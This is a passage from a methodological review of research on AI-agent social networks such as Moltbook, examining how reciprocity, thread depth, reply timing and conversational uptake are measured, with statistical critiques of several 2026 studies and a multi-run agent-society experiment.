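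These ratios don't mean much, however. Density falls as a network grows, because each agent can reply to only a tiny fraction of a large population. In a network of 120,000 agents, almost any amount of mutual contact therefore looks remarkable. The baseline is also unrealistic, because it assumes that replies are spread at random over the whole population, when some agents on the site comment on thousands of others.

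The agent eudaemon_0 illustrates the problem. In Li, Ma and colleagues' data, 1,244 agents had replied to it, and it had replied to 2,368 of the other 22,020. Based on the network's density, it would be expected to return about 0.5 of those 1,244 ties. But because it replied to nearly 11% of the population, it would return about 134 of them even if it chose whom to reply to without regard to who had replied to it. Compared with the density baseline, its activity alone would make it seem to favor agents that had replied to it.

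Unequal activity can also keep reciprocity low. An agent with Holtz's median figures, six incoming ties and one outgoing, can return at most one of the six. A script that has replied to 1,000 agents and heard from ten can have at most ten mutual ties. When activity is this unequal, r cannot reach 100%, so comparing it with 100% makes little sense.

A degree-preserving shuffle deals with both problems because it changes only who each agent's partners are. If the real network has more mutual pairs than its shuffled versions, agents are returning contact more often than expected from their activity alone.

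Hou and Ji (2026) ran such a test in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, using 17,417 agents and 161,320 arrows collected on 2 February. They found that three-agent patterns containing mutual ties were rarer than in the shuffled networks, and concluded that reciprocity on Moltbook is suppressed. If that is right, very active agents would account for all of the hundredfold excess over density, and agents would be returning contact less often than chance predicts.

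The evidence on reciprocity leaves some doubt. The paper defines reciprocity by arrows but gives no value for it in the text, and its pattern counts come from a random sample of 5,000 agents, which keeps only about 8% of the arrows. Nearly every connected pattern in the sample, mutual or not, was rarer than expected. A shuffle preserves the total number of arrows, so a shortage in some connected patterns has to be offset by a surplus in others, and a shortage across almost all of them may be a product of the sampling. Closed triangles were also rare in the sample, even though clustering in the full network was well above the shuffled level. Comparing the reciprocity r of the full network with its shuffled values would settle the question.

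### What a returned arrow leaves out

Suppose one agent posts orders and fifty others carry them out, each commenting "done" underneath. The reply network has fifty arrows pointing at the commander and a reciprocity of zero, although the commander controls what all the others do. If the commander then runs a script that thanks everyone who comments, reciprocity rises to 100% but the coordination doesn't change. Teaching can be missing from the network entirely, because agents that adopt a technique from a post without replying create no arrows.

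Instructions to reply out of courtesy can raise reciprocity without any real exchange. Instructions can also lower it just as easily, because an agent whose checklist doesn't include looking for replies will seldom answer them.

The measure also ignores order, subject and repetition. If B comments on A's post in January and A comments on an unrelated post by B in March, the pair counts as mutual even if neither agent has any record of the other. One comment in each direction counts as much as a hundred. Frequent contact does not imply an exchange either. When Zhang and colleagues ranked agent pairs by number of interactions, most pairs were one-way even among the top thirty.

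To find out whether agents form lasting ties, researchers have to follow pairs over time. It also helps to know whether the same pairs would form again if the population were restarted, which researchers can test in an experiment but not on a live forum.

### One world, ten runs

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built a society of 50 agents and ran it ten times from the same starting point. Each agent had a fixed persona, a memory it wrote itself and a queue of notifications. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages and join group workspaces. They had no task or instructions about whom to contact. An agent woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the runs differed only because the model's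 sampling is random, which also shifted the timing of the agents' turns.

In direct messages, reciprocity averaged 0.82, so recipients returned 82% of message ties. Counted by connected pairs of agents instead, the figure is 69%. Chance matters more here than on Moltbook because the group is so small. If each agent had written to ten of the other 49, for example, density would be 0.20 and ρ would be 0.77, which is still very high.

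These agents aren't necessarily four times as sociable as Holtz's. A direct message has a single intended reader, and the notification queue brings it to that reader's attention, while a comment on a public forum may never reach the person it answers. The experiment does show that low reciprocity isn't inherent to language-model agents, because they write back when messages reach them and they can remember their correspondents.

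In the first hours almost every agent was in touch with others, but most pairs soon stopped. Alisch and colleagues tracked each pair hour by hour. A pair that had been in contact for fewer than seven hours in a row had a 57% chance of falling silent in the next hour, and a silent pair had only a 1.4% chance of resuming. The chance of continuing rose with each consecutive hour of contact and levelled off at about seven, so the researchers called a pair that reached seven hours a sustained dyad. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each run became sustained dyads. An agent had about three such partners, and 58% of its sustained contact was with one of them.

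A "sustained" pair had an 81% chance of staying in contact from one hour to the next, which implies that the sustained state lasted only a little over five hours on average. An hour counts as contact even if one agent only reads the other's post, so a pair could in principle qualify when one agent never responds to the other.

### Do the same pairs come back?

If ties formed by chance, different pairs would form in each run. Alisch and colleagues compared the number of pairs that recurred across runs with two baselines. The simpler baseline gives every pair the same chance of becoming a sustained dyad. The stricter one keeps each agent's number of sustained partners in each run but shuffles who those partners are, to control for pairs that recur only because a few agents have many partners.

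| Runs in which a pair became a sustained dyad | Pairs observed | Expected, simple baseline | Expected, stricter baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 10 | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The number of pairs that recurred in at least four runs was more than six times what would be expected by chance under the simple baseline, but only 1.9 times under the stricter baseline, whose shuffle allows for sociability. The excess over the stricter baseline is statistically significant (p < 0.0025), and it persisted when the researchers set the threshold for a sustained dyad anywhere from five to ten hours, though not at four. But it amounts to only about 11 extra pairs out of 1,225. Most of the structure in any one run came from how sociable the agents were and from luck.

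Alisch and colleagues attribute the recurring pairs to combinations of stable features of the two agents, but neither baseline rules out timing as an explanation. All ten runs began with the same personas and schedules, so two agents whose turns fell close together at the start may have tended to meet early in every run. Giving the agents a new random schedule for each run would separate the effect of compatibility from that of timing.

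Similarity in personality explained little about which pairs lasted. Distance between two agents' scores on personality questionnaires had no detectable effect, and similarity between their persona texts had only a slight one. The emotions and traits the agents expressed when they first met were more informative. The researchers measured these by running each message through a separate language model and measuring that model's internal activity along directions associated with particular emotions and traits. Pairs whose expression was both similar and unusually strong became sustained dyads at 1.24 times the normal rate for emotions and 1.30 times for traits.

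Message counts predicted lasting ties better than expression at first contact did. The team trained statistical models on nine runs and had them predict the tenth, scoring each model by how often it ranked a pair that lasted above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. Expression at first contact scored 0.65. The score was 0.75 for a model that used how much the two agents communicated in that period, whether both took part, and how active they had been before. Adding expression to the full set of other features improved the score by only 0.001. An early two-way exchange is therefore a useful sign that a tie will last, even though one can infer little from reciprocity about what the agents exchange.

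### Swapping memories

The experimenters also gave one agent another's persona or memory. They first used an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, which scored very differently from the rest on a set of behavioural tests. Across twenty pairings with ordinary agents, swapping either the persona or the memory moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. An agent's accumulated record can therefore change its behaviour about as much as the description its designer wrote, which makes the uncertainty about what Moltbook agents remember more important.

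In a second swap, the researchers exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas in place. Each agent had a different regular partner. Leonard's was Mary Taylor, an agent the researchers did not alter. The researchers then let the world run for 24 hours and compared it with a control run that continued from the same moment without the swap.

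In the control run, Mary sent 574 messages to Leonard's account. After the memories of Leonard's and Jacquelynn's accounts were swapped, Mary sent Leonard's account none, even though it sent Mary 272. Mary instead began writing to Jacquelynn's account, which now carried Leonard's memory, and sent it 30 messages. Jacquelynn's account sent 37% of its messages to Leonard's former regular partners and only 10% to its own, which had received all of its messages in the control run.

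The experimenters changed two agents, and a third, Mary, which they had not changed, behaved differently in response. Shared instructions can't explain that, because Mary had the same model, persona and memory at the start of both runs. The evidence is narrow, however, because it comes from one pair of agents and a single 24-hour run in each condition. Across four swaps of this kind, recipients' choice of partners moved on average only about a third of the way towards the donor's. Some of that shift may reflect a general attraction to the most active posters, since those agents were also the most active donor's partners.

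### Other models, other personas

The same pairs have tended to form again across runs in only one configuration, Qwen with the original personas. Alisch and colleagues ran another ten worlds with the same personas on a different model, Llama 4 Scout. Those agents also formed selective pairs, but only 11 pairs recurred in three or more runs, compared with the 21 expected under the stricter baseline, and none recurred in four or more. An effect as large as the original would probably have shown up in these runs.

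Three other sets of personas, each run five times on the original model, also failed to beat the stricter baseline. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, since random groups of five from the original ten runs usually fail too. But the new sets fell below their baselines, while the groups from the original runs were above theirs on average.

Whether agents narrow their contacts to a few partners also depends on the model. In a single run with GLM-4.5-Air, agents sustained contact with an average of 23 of the 49 others. With Gemini 3.8 Flash the average was 39, although those agents made little use of what the world offered. There is little point in measuring which pairs recur when nearly every agent stays in contact with nearly every other.

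The lack of a task probably matters as well. An agent with nothing to accomplish loses nothing by dropping most of its contacts, and Alisch and colleagues expect that shared work or competition for scarce resources would preserve more ties. They also compared their agents with 113 people whose electronic badges recorded face-to-face encounters at a conference. The two populations were alike on several measures of contact but differed in their sustained ties. The comparison did not include reciprocity, because a badge records that two people faced each other but not which of them spoke.

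## Thread depth and whether conversations continue

Two agents can form a mutual pair without having a conversation. A thread, the tree of comments under a single post, is more informative because it links each comment to the message it answers, so researchers can check whether exchanges continue after the first reply. On Moltbook they seldom do, but several of the figures quoted as evidence measure the same thing, and gaps in the data make threads look shallower than they are.

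### Measuring a thread

Suppose A writes a post, B, C and D comment on it, and A then answers B. Four measures describe this thread:

- Depth is the number of reply steps between a comment and the post. The comments by B, C and D have depth 1 and A's answer has depth 2, so the mean depth is 1.25 and the maximum is 2.
- Width is the largest number of comments at any one depth, here three.
- The share of comments answered is 25%, because only B's comment drew a reply.
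- Author return records whether the author of the post comments in the thread, as A does here.

Published depths aren't always comparable. Holtz's mean depth of 1.07 is an average over comments, while the 1.38 that Eziz (2026) reports in *Fast Response or Silence* is the average maximum depth of a thread. Zhang and colleagues count a direct reply as depth 0 instead of 1, so their maximum of 4 is the same as Holtz's maximum of 5.

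### Most comments get no reply

In Holtz's data from Moltbook's first days, 93.5% of comments got no reply. Replies to comments were similarly rare in larger collections. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) found that 95.0% of 3.5 million comments answered the post directly rather than another comment. That share was 93.8% in the two weeks covered by *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) and 93.4% in the two months covered by *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026). In the table, the shares of direct replies for Holtz and Eziz are calculated from other figures in their papers.

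| Source | Period in 2026 | Direct replies to the post | Comments answered | Deepest comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 93% | 6.5% | 5 |
| Eziz | 28 January–4 February | 87% | 9.6% | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 88.8% | – | 5 |
| Li | First two weeks | 93.8% | – | – |
| Shekkizhar and Earle | 27 January–17 February | 95.0% | – | – |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | – | – | 47 |
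| Ayan | 27 January–29 March | 93.4% | – | 7 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted threads instead of comments. Of 519,297 threads with at least one comment, 85.6% were flat, meaning that no comment had a reply, and only 0.5% reached depth 3. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 to 99 comments were flat.

These two results are less contradictory than they look, because a larger thread has more chances to contain a reply to a comment. If every comment independently had Holtz's 6.5% chance of drawing a reply, 87% of threads with two direct replies would be flat, compared with 19% of threads with 25. Most threads on Moltbook are small, and the median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has two commenters. The share of flat threads therefore depends heavily on thread size as well as on how readily agents reply to each other.

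### One reply rate behind several figures

A simple model, known as a branching process, shows how the reply rate and depth are related. Suppose a post draws b direct replies, and every comment, whatever its depth, draws m replies on average. The thread then has b comments at depth 1, bm at depth 2, bm² at depth 3, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected totals are

number of comments = b(1 + m + m² + …) = b / (1 − m)

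sum of their depths = b(1 + 2m + 3m² + …) = b / (1 − m)²

Dividing the second total by the first gives

mean depth = 1 / (1 − m)

Holtz reports about 0.07 replies per comment, so the model predicts a mean depth of 1 / 0.93 = 1.075, close to the observed 1.07. Given the roughly 107,000 direct replies to posts, the model also predicts two or three comments at depth 5 and probably none at depth 6. The deepest comment observed was at depth 5. Because the low reply rate accounts for both the low mean depth and the low maximum, the three results are a single piece of evidence.

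Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. Every comment deeper than depth 1 replies to exactly one other comment, so the share of these nested comments equals the average number of replies per comment, m. Nested comments have a depth of at least 2, so the mean depth must be at least 1 + m. Ayan's figures are inconsistent with this, because 6.6% of the comments are nested but the reported mean depth is 1.03, when it should be at least 1.066.

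Mean depth rises steeply as m approaches 1. It is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. At m = 1, every thread eventually ends unless each comment draws exactly one reply, but the expected size is infinite, so a few very large threads dominate any sample. If m is above 1, some threads never end. At the low rates seen on Moltbook, mean depth is insensitive to changes in m. If agents replied to comments twice as often, raising m from 0.07 to 0.14, mean depth would rise only from 1.08 to 1.16.

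The model's weak point is its assumption that m is the same at every depth. In Eziz's data, agents sometimes replied to a comment but almost never replied to that reply. A direct reply to a post drew 0.153 replies on average, while a comment at depth 2 drew 0.008. A model with a constant reply rate predicted that 1.09% of threads would reach depth 3, but only 0.13% did. Zhang and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. With 11.2% of comments nested, a constant m would put about 1.3% of comments at depth 3 or beyond, but only 0.09% were that deep. The two studies used the same public archive, so they do not confirm each other independently.

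This may have changed later. In the discussions of 25 to 99 comments that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected over eight months, the median maximum depth was 3. At the rates Eziz measured, at most about 3% of threads with 25 direct replies would reach that depth. The three researchers removed threads flooded by spam, which would make the remaining threads look deeper, and since about 1 March the agents' checklist has included an instruction to answer replies first.

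### Silence or delay

When a comment has no reply, agents may have ignored it, or a reply may still be on its way. Averaging the waiting times of only the replies that arrived doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose every comment on one forum gets a reply after ten hours, while only one comment in ten on another forum gets a reply, but always within five seconds. The second forum looks more responsive if judged by the average wait.

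Eziz therefore separates whether a reply comes from how fast it comes. For any time limit, the share of comments that get a reply in time is

q = π × φ

where π is the share that get a reply at all and φ is the share of those replies that arrive within the limit. With a limit of five minutes, π is 9.61% and φ is 98.06%, so q is 9.42%. If every reply arrived within five minutes but agents replied no more often, q would rise only to 9.61%. If every comment got a reply at the present speed, it would rise to 98%. Silence, then, accounts for nearly all the missing replies, and delay for very few.

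Extending the limit to an hour raises q only to 9.82%. This is slightly higher than the share of comments ever answered, because the one-hour calculation leaves out unanswered comments from the last hour of data but keeps answered ones.

Eziz applied the same measures to six subreddits about programming, data science and AI during the same week. There, 36.2% of comments got a reply, and the median wait was 39 minutes, compared with 4.55 seconds on Moltbook.

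That median mostly describes communities that Eziz classified as social or casual, which had about 97% of the answered comments. In technical communities, only 1.7% of comments got a reply and the median wait was 104 seconds, with similar figures for philosophy. The subreddits were also technical, and when they are compared with only Moltbook's technical communities, the gap in reply rate is larger than in the overall figures and the gap in speed is smaller.

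Reply timing also changed abruptly after a 41.7-hour gap between 31 January and 2 February, during which the archive contains no comments. In the few hours of data before the gap, 30 of 2,856 comments (about 1%) got a reply, with a median wait of 513 seconds. After it, 9.7% got a reply, and the median wait was 4.55 seconds. Thirty replies are too few for a firm comparison. The fast replies may have come from a small number of scripts. Li found that four accounts, whose actions were often less than a second apart, wrote 32% of all comments in Moltbook's first two weeks.

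### A faint four-hour rhythm

Until 5 February, Moltbook's instructions asked agents to visit roughly every four hours. If many agents woke together, comments would arrive in waves. Eziz tested for this by placing the time of each comment on a circular four-hour clock and calculating

r = |(1/N) Σ exp(2πi t / 4 hours)|

where N is the number of comments and t the time of each one. The value is 0 if comments are spread evenly around the clock and 1 if they all fall at the same point in the cycle.

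Over the longest unbroken stretch of data, 63.5 hours with 220,461 comments, r was 0.0308. In a sample this large, a value that size would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.000005). But if the rhythm were a smooth wave, comments at its peak would be only about 6% more frequent than average. A separate frequency analysis found no clear four-hour signal.

One would also expect a weak rhythm from agents with perfectly regular timers that started at different times. Half might wake at noon and half at two o'clock, for instance, and with enough different starting times the comments would form a steady stream. The result therefore counts against synchronised waking but is little evidence either way on whether individual agents follow timers.

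### Replies within seconds

The median wait for the first comment on a post was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data, 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, and 18.5 minutes in Ayan's data. It is unclear why Ayan's median is so much longer. Ayan's collection captured only 78.8% of all comments, so it may have missed the earliest ones on busy posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues write in one passage that such fast replies are incompatible with reading a post and composing an answer, but they accept in another that an agent could do both within seconds. The second statement is correct. A model that produces 50 tokens (word fragments) a second can write a 40-word comment in about a second, and it reads text even faster. A reply after five seconds is good evidence that no person typed it, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to read the post.

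The gaps between an agent's actions are hard to interpret. The most active agent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' analysis had a median of 0.012 seconds between actions. No single process could write one comment after another at that speed. The owner may have been sending prepared text, or running many copies of the agent in parallel, each reading a different post. Long gaps are no better as evidence of reading, because a timer can delay a stock phrase by hours. To find out whether an agent used a post, researchers have to compare its comment with the post.

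### Authors rarely come back

A conversation under a post usually requires the post's author to return. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the author had commented in only 8.6% of threads. They give a figure of 30–40% for Reddit, citing a 2020 paper by Baumgartner and colleagues, but don't say which communities or threads the figure covers.

The 8.6% could be too high as a measure of conversation, because an author counts as present after any comment in the thread, even one that answers nobody. In 4,954 threads, the author wrote at least five comments in a row. The figure could also be too low, since the crawl often missed nested comments, which include authors' replies to commenters. Some authors will also have stopped running before they could return.

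When a post's author answers a commenter, the two become a mutual pair. In Eziz's data, only 1,621 of the 162,430 pairs were mutual, yet about 30,000 comments were nested. Mutual exchanges had a median of two messages, so post authors can have written only a small share of the nested comments. Most of the rest must have come from third parties or from agents replying to themselves. A comment at depth 2 is therefore weak evidence that a conversation continued.

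Agents return to threads, but often without answering anyone. In the average thread, 19.5% of comments came from an agent that had already commented there. Shekkizhar and Earle found one agent that had commented on the same post 1,002 times. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 39.5% of threads were hijacked, meaning that a single agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of the comments. This figure exaggerates the problem because it includes any thread whose only comment came from an agent other than its author.

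### Missing comments and borrowed baselines

Incomplete data tend to make threads look too flat, because nested comments are the most likely to be missing. Suppose a set of threads contains 80 direct replies and 20 nested comments, so m = 0.20. If a crawl captures all the direct replies but only half the nested comments, it records 10 nested comments out of 90 comments in total, and m appears to be 0.11.

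Moltbook's interface left out some nested comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected busy threads a second time to recover them and found a comment at depth 47. Ayan's data cover the same period plus another 20 days, but the deepest chain has only seven levels. The collection method probably explains the difference. Shekkizhar and Earle argue that nested comments are rare on the site itself, since three separately collected datasets agree. But if the collectors all relied on the same interface, their data would have the same gaps.

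Limits on the number of comments per post distort the largest threads, which also dominate any average over comments. In Ayan's data, 0.16% of posts account for 52.8% of all comments. Ayan describes these threads as mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. The 93.4% share of direct replies may therefore reflect those bots more than the typical agent.

A short observation period can miss slow exchanges, though it matters little for replies that arrive in seconds. About 6,000 of Holtz's 13,875 posts date from the last morning of data collection, so the data would not include replies made to them the next day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 7.5% of first comments took more than 24 hours to arrive.

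The human baselines make the contrast in depth look larger than it is. Holtz notes that Reddit threads commonly reach depth 10 or more "when conversations develop", which excludes threads where none develops. The Moltbook averages include such threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their median of two commenters with popular Reddit threads. In Eziz's sample of ordinary Reddit threads, the average maximum depth was only 2.17, compared with 1.38 on Moltbook.

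Eziz also matched 813 pairs of Moltbook and Reddit threads by topic, hour of posting and early activity. The Moltbook threads were on average 1.19 levels shallower. The pairs include only 2.3% of the Moltbook threads, and the Reddit data lost 1,570 comments during processing. Even so, this comparison is better than one with Reddit's most successful discussions, and it suggests that agents' threads are about one level shallower than people's.

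### Deep threads without a conversation

With m = 0.07, ordinary replying would be expected to produce essentially no comments at depth 47, even in a forum with millions of comments. Some agents must have replied at nearly every step to reach that depth. They may have had a long discussion, but two automatic repliers could produce a thread just as deep.

Suppose bot A writes a post and bot B comments on it. A answers every comment from B with "Great point, tell me more", and B answers every reply with "Thanks for asking". Each comment draws one reply, so m = 1 and the thread continues until someone stops a bot or the site imposes a limit. After 100 comments, the mean depth is 50.5, A has returned to the thread 50 times, the two bots have replied to each other, and every comment except the last has an answer. Each reply is triggered by the message before it, but its wording would be the same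 whatever that message contained.

One agent can build a deep thread alone by replying to itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that replies in longer chains more often repeated earlier content or were unrelated to it. This would fit automatic replying, though people also repeat themselves in long arguments.

Thread depth can also understate interaction. If one agent posts a programming error and another replies with a working correction, the exchange may be complete at depth 1. An agent may also respond to another comment by commenting on the post itself, which leaves the thread flat.

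## Whether replies use what they answer

To measure uptake, a reply's use of the specific content of the message it answers, researchers have to compare the two texts. Thread depth is not enough, because a useful correction may end a thread at depth 1, while two bots thanking each other can extend one to depth 50. On Moltbook, between two fifths and half of comments show no uptake by either of two automatic measures. The more extreme figures in the literature come from measures without a chance baseline.

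The idea of uptake, where a reply uses what it answers, comes from research on conversation and teaching. *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied how teachers in US maths lessons respond to students. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", the teacher might repeat the sum or ask where the 70 came from, and both replies use what the student said. The paper also lists a bare "Okay" as a possible form of uptake, but it doesn't count here because it could follow almost any message.

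### Counting shared words

The crudest measure takes two texts, drops common words such as "the" and "before", and compares the words that remain. If A is the set of content words in the reply and B the set in the message, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use exactly the same ones.

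Suppose an agent posts "My backup script deletes old logs before the upload finishes." Another post in the same community reads "My backup script ran twice and filled the disk with logs." The table shows the scores of four invented replies to the first post, and the scores the same replies would get under the second.

| Reply | Overlap with its own post | Overlap with the other post | Difference |
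|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "Verify the checksum after the upload." | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Compliment: "Great insight, thanks for sharing." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase: "So the script deletes logs before the upload finishes." | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Stock remark: "A backup script should keep logs." | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 0 |

The stock remark scores more than three times as high as the useful advice on raw overlap. Pairing each reply with another post corrects this, because the stock remark fits both posts equally well. Without the shuffled pairing, a researcher would mistake the community's usual vocabulary for a response to this post.

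Even with the correction, the paraphrase scores highest, although it tells the poster nothing new. If the specific reply had been "Verify the checksum first", it would have scored zero despite giving the same advice.

The choice of comparison post also affects the result. A post about poetry would share no words with the stock remark, so the remark would appear specific to the first post by a margin of 0.38. The comparison post should therefore come from the same community and preferably the same day. Even then, the two posts may differ in subject on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found no travel content in the travel community. Matching posts by their text would be safer.

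Similar posts also make it harder to match a good reply to the post it answers, since advice on one backup problem may fit another equally well. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* reports that Moltbook's communities are more homogeneous internally, and less distinct from one another, than Reddit's. A lower score on Moltbook than on Reddit could therefore result from similar posts as well as from inattentive replies.

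*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* offers another kind of baseline.

A 2026 study of people speaking a second language counts a speaker as taking up a partner's word only the first time the speaker uses it, and it uses a monologue recorded before the conversation to identify words the speaker was already using. Researchers could use an agent's earlier posts the same way. This would help identify words such as "memory", which Moltbook agents use constantly whatever they are answering.

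### Overlap figures without a baseline

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from word overlap that comments on Moltbook have no topical connection to the posts above them. They report the average Jaccard overlap between a direct reply and its post as 0.69% in one passage and 3.2% in another, and don't explain the difference. They don't compare either figure with the overlap when replies are shuffled across posts.

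Both figures are low, but Jaccard overlap is always low when a short comment answers a long post. If a comment has 10 different words, the post has 100, and three words appear in both, the overlap is 3/107, or 2.8%. Even if all ten of the comment's words came from the post, the overlap would be only 10%. An average of 3.2% is therefore compatible with comments that take a third of their words from the post.

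Holtz found an average overlap of 4.1% between randomly paired, distinct Moltbook messages. This is higher than the overlap the other study found between comments and their own posts, probably because the two studies treated common words differently or compared texts of different lengths. A baseline is useful only if it comes from the same texts, processed in the same way.

Other results from Zerhoudi and colleagues count against their conclusion. They sorted posts and comments into nine subjects, such as technology, economics and identity. For the average author, 53.1% of comments had the same subject as the post. The overall shares of the nine subjects imply that about 18% would match if comments were placed under posts at random, so the observed rate is about three times what chance predicts. A shared subject shows a topical connection but not uptake, since the stock remark about backups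 also has the right subject.

### Meaning and dependence

Embeddings can detect similarity between texts that use different words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. This measure also needs a shuffled baseline, because two texts about the same subject score high even if neither responds to the other. It is poor at detecting contradiction, because "the script deletes logs" and "the script never deletes logs" would probably get similar lists.

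More sophisticated measures aren't always better. Demszky and colleagues had experts rate 2,246 classroom exchanges for uptake and compared several measures with the ratings. The share of the student's words that the teacher repeated had a correlation of 0.523 with the ratings, higher than Jaccard overlap (0.450) or two sentence-embedding models (0.390 and 0.448). Jaccard overlap may have done worse because it penalises a teacher for adding words. Both embedding models date from before 2020, and newer ones may do better.

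Repetition misses some obvious cases. One student described multiplication as adding nine again and again, and the teacher answered, "okay, so repeated addition". The teacher had understood the point and named it with almost none of the student's words. To capture such replies, Demszky and colleagues measured how far a reply depends on the message before it. They trained a language model on 259,000 real exchanges, each accompanied by three random replies, to estimate the probability P that a given reply is the real one. For a message s, its reply t and random replies t′, the score is

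dependence = log 2 + ½ [log P(s, t) + average of log(1 − P(s, t′))]

The paper has a minus sign before the ½, which would make the score fall as dependence rises. If the model can't distinguish real replies from random ones, every probability is 0.5 and the score is 0. If it is always right and certain, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it gives the real reply a probability of 0.9 and each random reply 0.1, the score is 0.59. A reply can score below zero if the model gives it a low probability of being real.

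This measure of dependence already includes the shuffled pairing. Its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.540, slightly better than that of repetition, and it scored answers and reformulations higher than repetition did. The difference was clearer in written one-to-one tutoring, the setting most like a forum, where dependence predicted student satisfaction and repetition did not. Both measures missed an exchange in which a teacher thanked a student for a correction and then acted on it.

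On a forum, the model could learn to match subjects or writing styles instead of detecting uptake. To prevent this, the random replies would have to resemble the real one, for instance by coming from the same agent under other posts in the same community. If the model still picked the real reply, neither the agent's style nor the community's subject could explain its success.

### What comments on Moltbook contain

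Shekkizhar and Earle made the most detailed study of uptake on Moltbook. They merged three public datasets into a collection of 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments by 22,651 agents, then sampled about 50,000 comments with their posts. To calculate what they call specificity, they took each comment's Jaccard overlap with its own post and subtracted a shuffled baseline, the comment's average overlap with ten random posts.

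They found that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post, including 56% that had no content word in common with it. The other 9% presumably overlapped with their own post no more than with random ones. Still, comments on average overlapped more with their own posts than with random posts, even though the mean overlap for direct replies was only 2.4%, lower than the 3.2% that Zerhoudi and colleagues took as a sign of no connection.

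The 65% includes comments that discuss the post in different words. When Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the comparison with embeddings, 29% of the comments with no shared words were meaningfully closer to their own post than to random ones. These make up about 16% of all comments, so the share with no specific connection by either measure is at most about 49%. It could be as low as 40% if embeddings also linked the comments in the 65% that do share some words with their post, which are about 9% of all comments. The share could be higher under a stricter baseline that used posts from the same community, because the paper describes its comparison posts only as random.

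Longer comments were more specific by both measures. Agents that write more may also pay more attention to the post, but a five-word comment has few chances to match anything. Spam also produces irrelevant comments, and it affects averages over comments more than averages over agents.

Of the 5% of comments that answered another comment, 27% shared no content word with that comment, compared with 56% of direct replies to posts. Length can't easily explain the gap, because comments tend to be shorter than posts and offer fewer words to match. Shekkizhar and Earle acknowledge that the agents that write replies to comments may be more capable. They also suggest that language models respond better when the format gives them one message to answer, because they learned from turn-by-turn dialogue.

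The researchers call the overall pattern "interaction theater", partly because agents seem to vary their wording without responding to what they read. The evidence for varied wording is that 67.5% of agents with at least ten comments scored 0.8 or more on a compression test. The test measures how much space a second comment by the same agent adds when the two are compressed together; a near-copy adds almost nothing. But the researchers rejected the same test for comparing comments with posts because it gives nearly identical values for short texts. That objection also applies here, so the 67.5% is weak evidence of variety.

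### A language model as judge

A language model can also rate uptake directly. It receives a post, a comment and written instructions, and returns a score or a category. Unlike word counts, it can recognise a joke or an answer that shares no words with the question. Shekkizhar and Earle had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 2,000 comments from 1 to 5 for responsiveness and for new information, and place each in one of six categories. The model classed 28% of the comments as spam, 22% as off-topic, 17% as self-promotion, 13% as substantive, 12% as on topic but adding little, and 8% as generic affirmation.

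These shares are not estimates for Moltbook as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity, and did not adjust the shares for how common each group is on the site. Comparisons between the groups are more informative, and they show that word overlap, though crude, does separate better comments from worse ones. The model classed 42.6% of the high-specificity comments as substantive and gave them an average responsiveness of 3.29. The zero-specificity comments averaged 1.38, and about a third were spam.

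The model's ratings can be wrong, though the paper treats them as ground truth. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 200 of the same comments and chose the same category for 66.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.557, which implies that the models would have agreed about 24% of the time by chance. Both models come from the same company and may share biases, so they could agree on a wrong answer. Human ratings would show how often this happens. Another simple check would be to give the first model comments attached to the wrong posts. If it still rated many of them as responsive, it would be rewarding fluent writing.

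### Why the thirtieth comment adds few new words

If agents answer a post without regard to each other, their comments may repeat the same points. Shekkizhar and Earle measured this with marginal novelty, the share of a comment's words that no earlier comment in the thread contains:

novelty of comment k = (words in comment k that appear in no earlier comment) / (words in comment k)

They also applied it to pairs of adjacent words and calculated a version based on compression. The averages come from 20,000 posts with at least five comments.

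| Comment | New words | New word pairs | New by compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 82.2% | 92.4% | 73.9% |
| 5th | 63.2% | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| 10th | 44.7% | 69.3% | 50.3% |
| 15th | 32.3% | 53.9% | 38.9% |
| 30th | 9.7% | 18.4% | 13.2% |

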